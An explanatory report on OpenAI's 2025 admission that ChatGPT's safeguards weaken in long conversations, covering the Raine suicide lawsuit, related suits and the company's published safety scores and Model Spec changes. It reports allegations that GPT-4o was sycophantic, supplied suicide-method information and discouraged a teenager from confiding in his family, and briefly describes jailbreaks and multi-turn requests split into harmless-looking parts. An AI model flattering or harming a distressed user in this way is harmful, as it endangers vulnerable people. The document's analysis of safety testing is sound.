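# OpenAI's 2025 statement that ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations

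## The lawsuit, the statement and the safeguards it described

OpenAI, an American artificial intelligence company, launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. A user types a message, a language model replies, and the user can continue the conversation for as long as they want. Each message and its reply make up one turn. Conversations can range from one or two turns for a quick question to hundreds when someone talks about their life.

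On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI over his death. The same day, OpenAI published a blog post on how ChatGPT treats people in distress. The company wrote that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Safety training teaches a model which answers to refuse, soften or redirect. Someone in a crisis may talk to a chatbot for hours, or come back to it for months, so safeguards that fail in long conversations could do great harm.

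### The Raine complaint

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco County Superior Court. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), it was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI. Megan Garcia had brought a similar case the previous autumn against Character.AI, another chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, and the judge had let most of her claims proceed.

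The Raines claim wrongful death, negligence and strict liability, a rule that makes the maker of a defective product liable for the harm it causes even if the maker took care. *OpenAI*, a page on the case by the legal news service MLex, lists two grounds for the liability claims, defective design and failure to warn, and adds a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI's statement of the same day bears most closely on failure to warn, because such a claim depends largely on what a maker knew about a danger and what it told its customers.

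The facts in the complaint are the Raines' account, and no court has tested them. Adam used GPT-4o, which his parents describe as humanlike and prone to sycophancy, meaning a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or safety. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) sets out the events as the Raines allege them. Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024 for homework and other everyday tasks, then started talking to it about his state of mind. In December he told it he was having suicidal thoughts. He survived an attempt in March and died in April. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, helped him with a suicide note and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that it sometimes pointed him to crisis resources but often did not.

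The Raines also cite counts from the chat logs, in which Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages as self-harm content but that the company never ended the conversations. The complaint therefore faults OpenAI both for what ChatGPT wrote and for failing to act on what its monitoring detected. The Raines later amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had also weakened its rules on conversations about self-harm.

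OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death in a court filing in November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

### The statement on long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) names neither Adam Raine nor the lawsuit. It refers only to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people who had used ChatGPT in acute crises. OpenAI said it had written on the subject a few weeks earlier and had planned to share more after its next major update, but the recent cases persuaded it to do so sooner. This explanation does not show whether OpenAI had always meant to include the passage on long conversations.

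The passage is one paragraph in a section on where the systems fall short, and almost every phrase in it is qualified. OpenAI begins with the favourable case, that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges". This concedes that reliability depends on length but gives no figures, so the drop could be from 99.9 to 99 per cent or from 95 to 50. The word "common" is somewhat reassuring because it implies that most use is of this kind. OpenAI did not say what share of conversations are longer, or whether people in distress are over-represented in them.

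OpenAI then writes "We have learned over time", which admits that it had been learning of the problem for some period before the statement. It did not say when that period began, or whether it had learned from its own tests, from monitoring live conversations or from complaints. The date could matter a good deal to the Raines' failure-to-warn claim, because Adam was using ChatGPT from September 2024 to April 2025.

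OpenAI said it had learned that the safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It hedged the claim twice, with "can" and "sometimes", and did not define "long". The example that follows in the post, "many messages over a long period of time", combines the number of messages with the hours or weeks they take, which may be quite different things for a language model. The model writes each reply from the text in its context window, which is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Two hundred short messages may fill less of the window than ten long ones, and a week's pause between messages adds no text by itself. OpenAI did not describe the problem in terms of the context window, so an outside researcher who wanted to reproduce it would not have known from the post how long a test conversation to build.

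OpenAI came closest to an explanation when it wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". "Parts of" implies that the rest of the training holds, though OpenAI did not identify which parts degrade. "May" could mean that the decline happens only in some conversations, or that OpenAI was unsure of the cause. "Degrade" is imprecise, because training sets a model's internal parameters before release and ordinary conversation does not alter them. A user who opens a new chat gets the same model. Over a long conversation, the text that the model works from changes, and this changes the behaviour that the training produces.

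In OpenAI's example, the model responds properly the first time a user brings up suicidal intent, by referring them to a hotline, but much later in the conversation it "might eventually offer an answer that goes against our safeguards". This is more serious than failing to mention a hotline, because the model gives an answer that its training should have prevented. A test of its first reply would not have found the problem. OpenAI called this "exactly the kind of breakdown we are working to prevent", which implies that it had not yet prevented it.

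The resemblance to the Raine case is plain but limited. Adam exchanged messages with ChatGPT for about seven months, and his parents say that it sometimes gave him crisis resources and sometimes gave harmful replies. Safeguards that weakened as conversations grew could explain this, but so could safeguards that worked unevenly from the beginning, which would be a different fault and is equally consistent with the parents' account. OpenAI distinguished one long conversation from a series of separate ones. It said that it was strengthening its protections in long conversations, but was still "researching ways" to make the model respond properly when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another.

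The statement's largest omission is which model it described. OpenAI wrote of "our safeguards" in general, although GPT-5 had just become ChatGPT's default model that August. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance and sycophancy compared with GPT-4o, and gave over 25 per cent fewer "non-ideal" replies in mental health emergencies. It gave no starting rate for that last figure, so the number of bad replies that remained is unknown. It also made no such comparison for long conversations. A reader in August 2025 could not tell whether the weakness belonged mainly to GPT-4o or whether GPT-5 shared it, although the passage's present tense suggests that OpenAI still had the problem.

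OpenAI's post cited neither a system card nor the Model Spec, which could have supplied details missing from the post. A system card reports the results of a model's safety tests at release, and could have included failure rates by conversation length. The Model Spec is the company's public statement of how its models should behave, and could have provided a standard for what counts as a failure.

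OpenAI's statement to reporters about the lawsuit was even shorter. A spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that the company sympathized with the family and was reviewing the filing, and Arshad received the same sentence for *Fortune*. It contained nothing about long conversations or the allegations. The journalists had to connect the suit with the post themselves, and they chose different parts of it. Bloomberg Government reported the plans for blocking content and reaching emergency services but left out the passage on long conversations. Arshad mentioned that passage, but as a commitment to strengthen safeguards in a future update. OpenAI had in fact tied its next GPT-5 update to a different problem, calming users who are losing touch with reality, and had given no date or release for fixing safeguards in long conversations.

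OpenAI's statement of 26 August described protections that generally work but sometimes break down. The Raines made a more fundamental criticism in their lawsuit of the same day, writing that their son's death "was not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of deliberate design choices. If they are right, better safeguards would fix only part of the problem, because the product's warmth and readiness to agree would still draw vulnerable people into the kind of conversation in which safeguards fail. OpenAI partly anticipated this charge, writing that its goal "isn't to hold people's attention" and that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks.

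### The safeguards a message meets

OpenAI called its protections a "stack of layered safeguards" and the principle behind them defence in depth, meaning that a later layer should catch what an earlier one lets through. How much this improves safety depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons, and the post gives some grounds to doubt that they do.

The first safeguard for a user in distress is the model's own training, which is the layer OpenAI said may degrade in long conversations. Since early 2023, OpenAI wrote, it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive, empathic language. If someone writes that they want to hurt themselves, the model should decline to help with that, acknowledge their feelings and steer them towards help. With GPT-5, OpenAI added a training method called safe completions, which teaches the model to be as helpful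 as it can within safety limits, for instance by giving a general answer where a detailed one could be dangerous.

The next safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate models that score a message or reply for a risk such as self-harm and can trigger a block or an alert. OpenAI wrote that it automatically blocks replies that its classifiers identify as contrary to the model's safety training, and that it applies stronger protections to minors and to people who use ChatGPT without logging in. It blocks images of self-harm for everyone. In principle, classifiers are well placed to compensate when the model's own safeguards fail, since a classifier that judges each reply separately need not be influenced by earlier turns. OpenAI did not explain how much of a conversation its classifiers process.

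OpenAI's second admission in the post was that its classifiers had also failed to block some content they should have, usually "because the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". Its remedy was to tune the thresholds. A system of this kind typically scores content for severity and blocks whatever scores above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the dangerous replies that were scored too low, but it also blocks more harmless ones, such as a reply to a student writing about suicide prevention. It does not make the scores more accurate. OpenAI gave no error rate here either, and did not say whether the underestimates become more frequent as conversations get longer. If they do, both layers would be weakest in the same conversations.

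The third safeguard is referral to a crisis line. ChatGPT directs people who express suicidal intent to 988, the suicide and crisis hotline, in the United States, to Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and to the directory findahelpline.com elsewhere. OpenAI wrote that this logic "is built into model behavior", which means the referral is a product of training, like the refusals, rather than of a fixed rule that inserts the number whenever a user raises the subject. It can therefore also weaken in long conversations, as in OpenAI's example of a conversation that starts with a correct referral and later goes wrong.

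ChatGPT also nudges people to take a break during what OpenAI calls very long sessions, though OpenAI does not specify in the post how long a session must be before the reminder appears. This is the only safeguard in the post that responds to length itself. The reminder is addressed to the user, who can ignore it, and OpenAI did not claim that it affects the replies that follow.

The last safeguard OpenAI described is human review. When it detects a user who is planning to harm others, it routes the conversation to a small team of reviewers who can ban the account. If they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may refer the case to the police. The post described no similar review for users at risk of suicide, so no person would be involved unless the user followed the advice to call someone. OpenAI said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement"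 out of respect for privacy, given how private people's exchanges with ChatGPT are. There is a case for this restraint, since people who fear a police visit may stop confiding in anyone. But OpenAI's privacy argument addressed only police referral, which is a separate step from human review. The Raines criticize this gap, alleging that OpenAI had the means to stop dangerous conversations and flag them for human review, that it used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material, and that it chose not to do so for self-harm.

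The rest of the post is a list of plans. OpenAI intended to offer one-click access to emergency services and was considering a network of licensed therapists reachable through ChatGPT. It was also exploring ways to contact a friend or relative, and it promised parental controls "soon", the only item with even a rough date. Most of these measures would involve another person, so they could help a user even if the model's replies had gone wrong. However, either the user or a system that recognises the danger would still have to trigger them.

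### The litigation up to December 2026

Seven more suits followed the Raine case in early November 2025. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, two groups that sue technology companies, filed them in California state courts on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide (Fortune, 2025). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

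On 14 November the lawyers behind the seven suits asked to coordinate those cases with the Raines'. Coordination is a California procedure that brings related suits from different counties before one judge, who can manage the exchange of evidence and rule once on shared legal questions. The families keep their separate claims. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted the request in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February. The coordinated proceeding is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431.

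Judge Murphy's order covers twelve suits: five from San Francisco, five from Los Angeles and one each from Alameda and San Diego. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) had counted thirteen after the hearing. The difference is probably a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton, which was on the plaintiffs' list. The judge left it out because he had no sign that the lawyers had given proper notice of it. The order also paused all the cases until a trial judge took them over.

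The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases in the original coordination request involve wrongful death claims, and that two, those over Adam Raine and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, involve minors. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, written from the plaintiffs' side, describes the shared issue as whether GPT-4o is defective. The motion to coordinate the cases, which the San Francisco Superior Court granted, lists among the alleged defects a persistent memory for intimate details, heightened sycophancy and an insistence on "multi-turn engagement". It presents long conversations as something OpenAI designed for, whereas the company's post had treated them as a condition under which its safeguards weaken. The motion also cites OpenAI's claim of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, a scale at which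 a failure that happens only "sometimes" could still affect a great many people.

The central legal questions were still open in May 2026, when National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* surveyed them. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings. If the court accepts that description, the strict liability claims may fail, because product liability law applies to products. In the Character.AI case, however, the judge treated the chatbot as a product, at least for claims about specific design features. OpenAI may also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what others post, or argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. It is also unsettled how a court should apply the ordinary design defect test to a language model.

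Rulings so far have dealt with procedure. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Adams's son just because a state case over his mother's death was already under way. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes him as finding the allegations different enough for both cases to proceed at the same time. In the coordinated proceeding, Judge Ethan P. Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August, with four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a steering committee of six, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). MLex names Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI.

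The number of suits has kept growing. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate actions against OpenAI. The actions share outside counsel and large passages of text. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted five private complaints in the same week. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits in San Francisco that week, one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib.

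Another San Francisco suit concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy who died after GPT-4o allegedly gave her a plan for coming off her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the suit joins the coordinated claims, so February's count of twelve is a minimum. Her parents' argument relies partly on OpenAI's Model Spec, which does not let users override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text but gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that Wan had used a discontinued model. The company removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, the day after she died.

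KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. About fifteen months after the Raines sued, the coordinated cases appear to have no trial date and no ruling on whether ChatGPT was defective or caused any of the deaths.

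## What OpenAI had claimed and measured before August 2025

In August 2024, OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-4o on requests for self-harm instructions. Adam Raine started using ChatGPT the next month and died in April 2025. OpenAI published a much weaker score that August. Between the two reports, the company apologised for a sycophantic update and revised its written rules on how ChatGPT should talk about suicide. All of these documents are relevant to the Raines' failure-to-warn claim.

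### The GPT-4o system card

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* came out on 8 August 2024, almost three months after the model, and deals mostly with the risks of giving the model a voice. Its self-harm results are in an appendix and use a metric called not_unsafe, the share of test replies that contain no disallowed content. The self-harm category covered requests for instructions. The version of GPT-4o then in ChatGPT and a newer version both scored 1.0 in text, and the newer version also scored 1.0 in speech.

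OpenAI graded the text of the replies with an automated classifier. It did not state how many prompts it used, or whether any of them followed earlier turns in a conversation. It also appears to have rounded the scores to two decimal places, so a score of 1.0 could mean a failure rate of up to half a per cent. On a measure of excessive caution in the same table, GPT-4o refused roughly one in ten harmless requests.

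Besides using fixed prompts, OpenAI had more than 100 outside testers, known as red teamers, try to draw harmful behaviour from the model between early March and late June 2024. Their subjects included self-harm. The first of four phases used single-turn conversations, the second mixed single-turn and multi-turn ones, and the last two used only multi-turn ones.

In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), Matthew and Maria Raine claim that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o's safety "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts". That may be a fair description of the published self-harm score, but it leaves out the red teaming. Still, the red teaming offers little reassurance about long conversations, because OpenAI did not report how long the conversations were or how often testers obtained self-harm content, and the testing focused on the new voice features.

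The Raines also allege, citing press reports, that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week so that it could launch GPT-4o on 13 May, a day before a Google event. According to the system card, red teamers started about two months before the launch and were still working more than a month after it, but these dates don't settle whether the allegation is true.

OpenAI came closest to discussing prolonged use in a passage on emotional reliance. During early testing, it noticed users writing to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. OpenAI thought these cases seemed benign but wanted to investigate how such effects "might manifest over longer periods of time". It added that a model's ability to store personal details and bring them up later makes the product compelling but could also foster dependence. OpenAI did not connect this concern about users' attachment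 with the reliability of safeguards.

In the card, OpenAI promised to study emotional reliance further but reported no measurement of it. In a later post written with the MIT Media Lab, the company said ChatGPT "isn't designed to replace or mimic human relationships" but accepted that people might use it that way. OpenAI had long tested new models on suicide and self-harm, but it added emotional reliance to those baseline tests only in October 2025, with *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*.

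### The sycophantic update and the post on healthy use

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update that led GPT-4o to flatter users, validate their doubts and reinforce their negative emotions. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had given users' immediate reactions too much weight and "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". The Raines quote this line in their amended complaint. OpenAI was admitting a mistake in how it shaped the model's personality, which does not imply that it knew of safeguards failing late in a conversation.

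OpenAI described the mechanism in a second post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In this stage of training, the model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to produce replies like the ones that scored well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI thought this signal had probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. Together, the update's changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made the problem worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

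OpenAI also said that the safety tests that could block a model's release focused on direct harm by malicious users. That description poorly fits someone in despair, who may talk for weeks without making a request that looks like an attack. OpenAI did test answers to questions about suicide and health, but it had no release test for sycophancy and had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the pre-release review.

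Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the April model was slightly off. The company released it anyway because the results of offline evaluations, which use a fixed set of conversations, looked good and the users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. It also acknowledged that many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

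Adam died two weeks before the April update, so it cannot have contributed to his death. He had used only earlier versions of GPT-4o, and OpenAI fixed the update by restoring an earlier version, which it described as more balanced. If the Raines are right about how ChatGPT treated their son, going back to that version did not solve the problem they describe.

On 4 August OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had at times failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It called such cases rare but gave no rate, and it did not mention suicide. It presented the break reminders it introduced that day as a way to keep users in control of their time, and did not suggest that ChatGPT itself might become less safe in a long session.

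OpenAI had nevertheless started to look at longer exchanges. More than 90 physicians in over 30 countries had helped it write scoring guides for "complex, multi-turn conversations". OpenAI evidently thought such conversations needed their own evaluation, but it may not yet have found that safeguards weakened in them.

OpenAI claimed that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but it also wrote in the post that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful. A lonely user who came back every night for comfort would count as a success on that measure. This gives some support to the Raines' argument about engagement, although the measure would also count a student who came back every day for homework help.

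### The two test sets in the GPT-5 system card

Three days later, OpenAI published its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reported results from two tests of disallowed content. The older test, the Standard evaluation, consists of requests for material that OpenAI's policies forbid, and recent models score almost perfectly on it. OpenAI wrote that the test "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes in safety and that the company would soon stop publishing the results. Near-perfect scores cannot show which model is safer or how close any of them is to failing on something harder.

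The newer test, the Production Benchmarks, uses conversations that resemble those on the live service. OpenAI had introduced it with an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. OpenAI described the test as "highly multiturn", meaning that the user and the model exchange several messages per conversation. It deliberately made this set harder and told readers to expect lower scores. It did not report the typical number of turns with the results, so the conversations may have been much shorter than those in the Raine case, which ran to hundreds of turns.

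OpenAI used language models to grade both tests. The not_unsafe score measures only whether the tested model avoided producing content forbidden by the relevant policy, so a curt refusal passes, as does a careful reply that helps someone reach a crisis line. The graders can also make mistakes. OpenAI reported 75 per cent agreement with human reviewers for a separate grader that checks factual claims, but gave no comparable figure with its safety scores.

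The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* gives GPT-4o's scores in the category "self-harm/instructions" as 100 per cent on single prompts and 73.5 per cent on multi-turn dialogues, and attributes both to the GPT-5 system card. The first score matches the 1.0 that OpenAI had published a year before. The second would mean that GPT-4o produced disallowed content in more than a quarter of the multi-turn test cases. The complaint describes the scores as success rates for "identifying" self-harm content, but a not_unsafe score is based on what the model wrote, whether or not it recognised a risk.

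OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, not as a representative sample of live use, so the 73.5 per cent score does not imply that GPT-4o failed in a quarter of real conversations about self-harm. The tested version may also have differed from the one Adam used. OpenAI noted that its comparison figures for live models came from their latest versions, and by May 2025 it had made five major updates to GPT-4o.

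OpenAI did not say on 26 August whether its new model, GPT-5, shared the weakness, but GPT-5's results on the same test are relevant to that question. The fast model that replaced GPT-4o, gpt-5-main, did better than GPT-4o in some categories and worse in others. OpenAI reported statistically significant improvements in two categories of illicit behaviour, but not in self-harm.

GPT-5 made clearer progress on sycophancy. On an offline evaluation where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking 0.040. In early measurements of replies sampled from live use, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying users. OpenAI had no comparable result for emotional dependency or distress, which it wrote were hard to measure, partly because they appeared uncommon.

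### Whether the gap measures degradation

The Raines argue that testing on single prompts "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores" and concealed a danger in the long conversations that GPT-4o encouraged. The two tests differ in difficulty as well as length, so we cannot tell from the scores how much of the fall from 100 to 73.5 per cent was due to length. OpenAI later described a decline in long conversations but gave no figure for it.

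The published scores are compatible with either a small or a large contribution from the earlier turns. If GPT-4o would have passed 75 per cent of the harder cases had users made the same requests in their first message, the earlier turns would account for 1.5 percentage points of the gap. If it would have passed 99 per cent, they would account for 25.5 points.

A conversation can also be hard without being long. A user may need only three or four turns to present a request as fiction or divide it into parts that each look harmless. A model that failed such a test would be weak in multi-turn conversations, but its safety training would not necessarily have degraded with length. Scores were also low outside self-harm, with OpenAI reporting 0.724 on threatening hate speech for o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. One would expect this if the whole test set was difficult, but it could also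 reflect an effect of length, since these conversations had several turns too.

To isolate the effect of conversation length, a test would have to keep the request the same. OpenAI used a similar design in its jailbreak tests, reported in the same system card. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI inserted a known jailbreak into examples from its ordinary safety test and applied the same graders. Because the underlying request stayed the same, the jailbreak's effect was easier to see.

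A researcher could do the same with length by giving one version of the model the same request on its own and after 10, 50 and 200 turns of earlier conversation, while keeping the settings, stored memories and grader the same. Some of the earlier conversations should concern everyday subjects and others distress, because a model may respond to the mood of a conversation as well as its length. The test should also vary the number of turns separately from the amount of text, since only the text fills the context window. The researcher would need to repeat each test several times, because the model can answer the same message differently.

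The researcher would also have to decide whether to script the model's earlier replies or let the model write them. Scripting gives every run the same history, which makes the runs easier to compare. Letting the model write its own replies is closer to real use, where one lax answer may make the next more likely. If the share of safe replies fell as a harmless, scripted conversation got longer, length would be the likely cause.

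The weaker score matters to the lawsuit even without such a test. If the Raines cite it correctly, OpenAI knew by 7 August that GPT-4o often gave forbidden self-harm content in difficult conversations modelled on real use, and it published that result 19 days before its statement. This undercuts the Raines' claim that the company admitted the flaw only after their suit had exposed its testing. But the result was a poor warning to users, because OpenAI put it in a technical document, attributed low scores to a harder test, and did not tell readers that safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew. It also came almost four months after Adam's death. The card does not show when OpenAI first obtained such results, which may matter more to the failure-to-warn claim than when it published them.

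### The written rules on conversations about suicide

In the *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines also blame OpenAI's decision to remove a rule against engaging on self-harm, and they call its account of safeguards degrading over many turns a "distraction" from that decision. They say that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning, even in a first exchange. If so, degradation cannot explain those failures. This argument is somewhat at odds with their use of the 73.5 per cent score, although a model could fail in first exchanges and also degrade over many turns.

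The rule the Raines have in mind comes from guidelines of July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's launch. As quoted in the complaint, they required ChatGPT to refuse requests for certain inappropriate content, including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", with a reply such as "I can't answer that". The Raines read this as a ban on any discussion of suicide. The quoted words are narrower, because someone who writes that they want to die has not asked for such content. OpenAI may still have applied the rule more broadly in training.

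OpenAI published the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024) on 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. According to the Raines' complaint, the draft said that when users raised mental health, ChatGPT should give them a space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and provide crisis resources when applicable, but "should not change or quit the conversation". The Raines allege that OpenAI replaced refusal with this rule to keep people engaged, and that the change "reprogrammed" ChatGPT just before OpenAI released a model designed to hold their attention.

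The draft does not support so abrupt a change. OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form". It intended the document to guide the researchers and data labellers who produce examples for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its replies. Publishing the draft therefore did not change ChatGPT by itself. However, parts of it came from documentation that OpenAI had already used in training, so the rule on mental health could have been in force earlier. This would fit the company's statement of 26 August 2025, which dated its training in supportive language to early 2023. By that account, OpenAI had replaced the refusal policy well before GPT-4o, which weakens the link the Raines draw between the new rule and the launch.

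The Raines write in one passage that the 2024 Model Spec removed the requirement to refuse any discussion of suicide, and in another that it "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests". Both can be true if ChatGPT was supposed to withhold instructions but keep talking about the user's feelings. The Raines also object that ChatGPT had to assume good intentions and could not ask users to clarify what they meant. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* does list assuming the best intentions as a default behaviour, but it also lists asking clarifying questions when necessary.

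The next version at issue, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), is dated 12 February 2025, two months before Adam died. The Raines point out that it moved self-harm from the section on disallowed content to a heading about taking extra care in risky situations, where ChatGPT was to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm". They see this as a demotion because copyrighted material stayed among the things ChatGPT had to refuse.

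Self-harm instructions were still unacceptable after OpenAI moved the rule. The complaint itself quotes the new version's statement that ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, listed "Do not encourage self-harm" as a separate rule next to one against facilitating illicit behaviour, which makes it hard to read the new position as permission.

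The Raines have a better case on the wording about mental health. In May 2024, ChatGPT was supposed to encourage users to seek support and to provide crisis resources when applicable. In February 2025, it was supposed to gently encourage them "to consider seeking additional support" when appropriate, praise their positive behaviour "and/or" provide crisis resources. Read literally, this made providing crisis resources one option among several. The instruction to stay in the conversation became firmer, changing from "should not" to "never change or quit the conversation". The revision also added warnings, including ones against normalising harmful behaviour and offering unrealistic reassurance.

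According to the *First Amended Complaint*, Adam's use rose after this revision, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. The timing is consistent with the Raines' theory, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have turned to ChatGPT more often under any rules. The new wording also could have affected ChatGPT's replies only once OpenAI had put it into practice, and the complaint does not establish when, or whether, OpenAI did so for the versions Adam used. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI committed to publishing new versions of the spec in a public repository, which lets outsiders compare the rules but not see which version OpenAI used to train each model.

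There is also a clinical case for staying in the conversation. Crisis lines generally train their staff to listen without judgement, because a person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may take an abrupt refusal as rejection and stop looking for help. OpenAI makes a similar argument for ChatGPT, describing it as a "supportive space" that can guide people towards friends, family or a professional. But a human counsellor can judge how immediate the danger is and call for help, whereas in early 2025 ChatGPT could do little more than recommend seeking it.

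The Raines cite an open letter dated 17 September 2025, in which a group of clinicians recommended how ChatGPT should respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. It should immediately make clear that it is not human and cannot provide the support they need, then direct them to someone they trust or to a crisis line. This is more cautious than the Model Spec, but unlike the bare "I can't answer that" of 2022, it gives the user someone to turn to. The letter therefore offers stronger support for the Raines' complaint that ChatGPT kept talking than for restoring the old rule.

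ChatGPT can in principle keep talking with a distressed user and still withhold instructions, but continuing the conversation makes this harder to guarantee. A user who gets supportive replies has a reason to keep talking, and the conversation may grow long enough that, by OpenAI's later account, the model becomes less reliable at withholding instructions.

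## Why safeguards weaken as a conversation grows

OpenAI gave no cause for the weakness it described. In its example, ChatGPT correctly refers a user to a hotline but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks the rules. There are at least two possible explanations. ChatGPT may have the same small chance of failing in every reply, so that anyone who sends enough messages will eventually get a bad one (exposure). Or the chance of failure may rise as the conversation gets longer (degradation), which is what OpenAI asserted.

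Starting a new chat would help if the old conversation had weakened the safeguards, but it would not lower a failure rate that is the same in every reply.

### How a small failure rate adds up

*News Alert* (2025), a summary by the Raines' side of their amended complaint, puts Adam's use in April 2025 at 300 chats a day, 17 per cent of them containing self-harm language, or 51 a day. Suppose that each of the 51 received one reply, that 99 per cent of such replies are safe, and that a failure in one reply has no effect on the next. The chance that all 51 are safe is then 0.99 to the power of 51, or about 60 per cent. Over a week, with 357 replies, it is about 3 per cent, and the average number of unsafe replies is between three and four. If 99.9 per cent of replies are safe, the chance of no failures rises to about 95 per cent for a day and about 70 per cent for a week.

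Neither rate was measured, but GPT-4o's perfect 2024 score could have been rounded up from a true rate as low as 99.5 per cent. At that rate, someone who sent 51 such messages a day would have about a one in six chance of a week without an unsafe reply. A model with a perfect published score could therefore give a heavy user an unsafe reply in most weeks, even if its safeguards never weakened. The failure rate in ordinary conversation may have been lower, though, because the test prompts asked for self-harm instructions and most messages that mention self-harm do not.

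The figure of 51 is doubtful because *News Alert* does not define a chat. In ChatGPT a chat usually means a whole conversation, but 300 conversations a day would be one every five minutes around the clock, so the family's lawyers probably counted messages. If they counted ChatGPT's messages as well as Adam's, about 25 turns a day would have contained self-harm language. At 99 per cent reliability per turn, the chance of a week without a failure would be about 17 per cent.

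The family's other counts also suggest a lower number. The summary gives 200 chats a day in March, 11 per cent of them with self-harm language. At those rates, March and early April would have produced about 1,200 such messages, but the Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 over the whole period. The daily figures may be peaks, or the lawyers may have defined self-harm language more broadly than OpenAI's classifiers did. Even with 377 replies, each with a 99 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is about 2 per cent.

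Now suppose that all 51 of the day's replies come in one conversation, and the failure rate rises steadily from 0.1 per cent for the first to 1.9 per cent for the last. The average is 1 per cent, and the chance that all 51 are safe is again about 60 per cent. A developer who had tested only opening replies would have found 99.9 per cent of them safe and expected a 95 per cent chance that all 51 would be.

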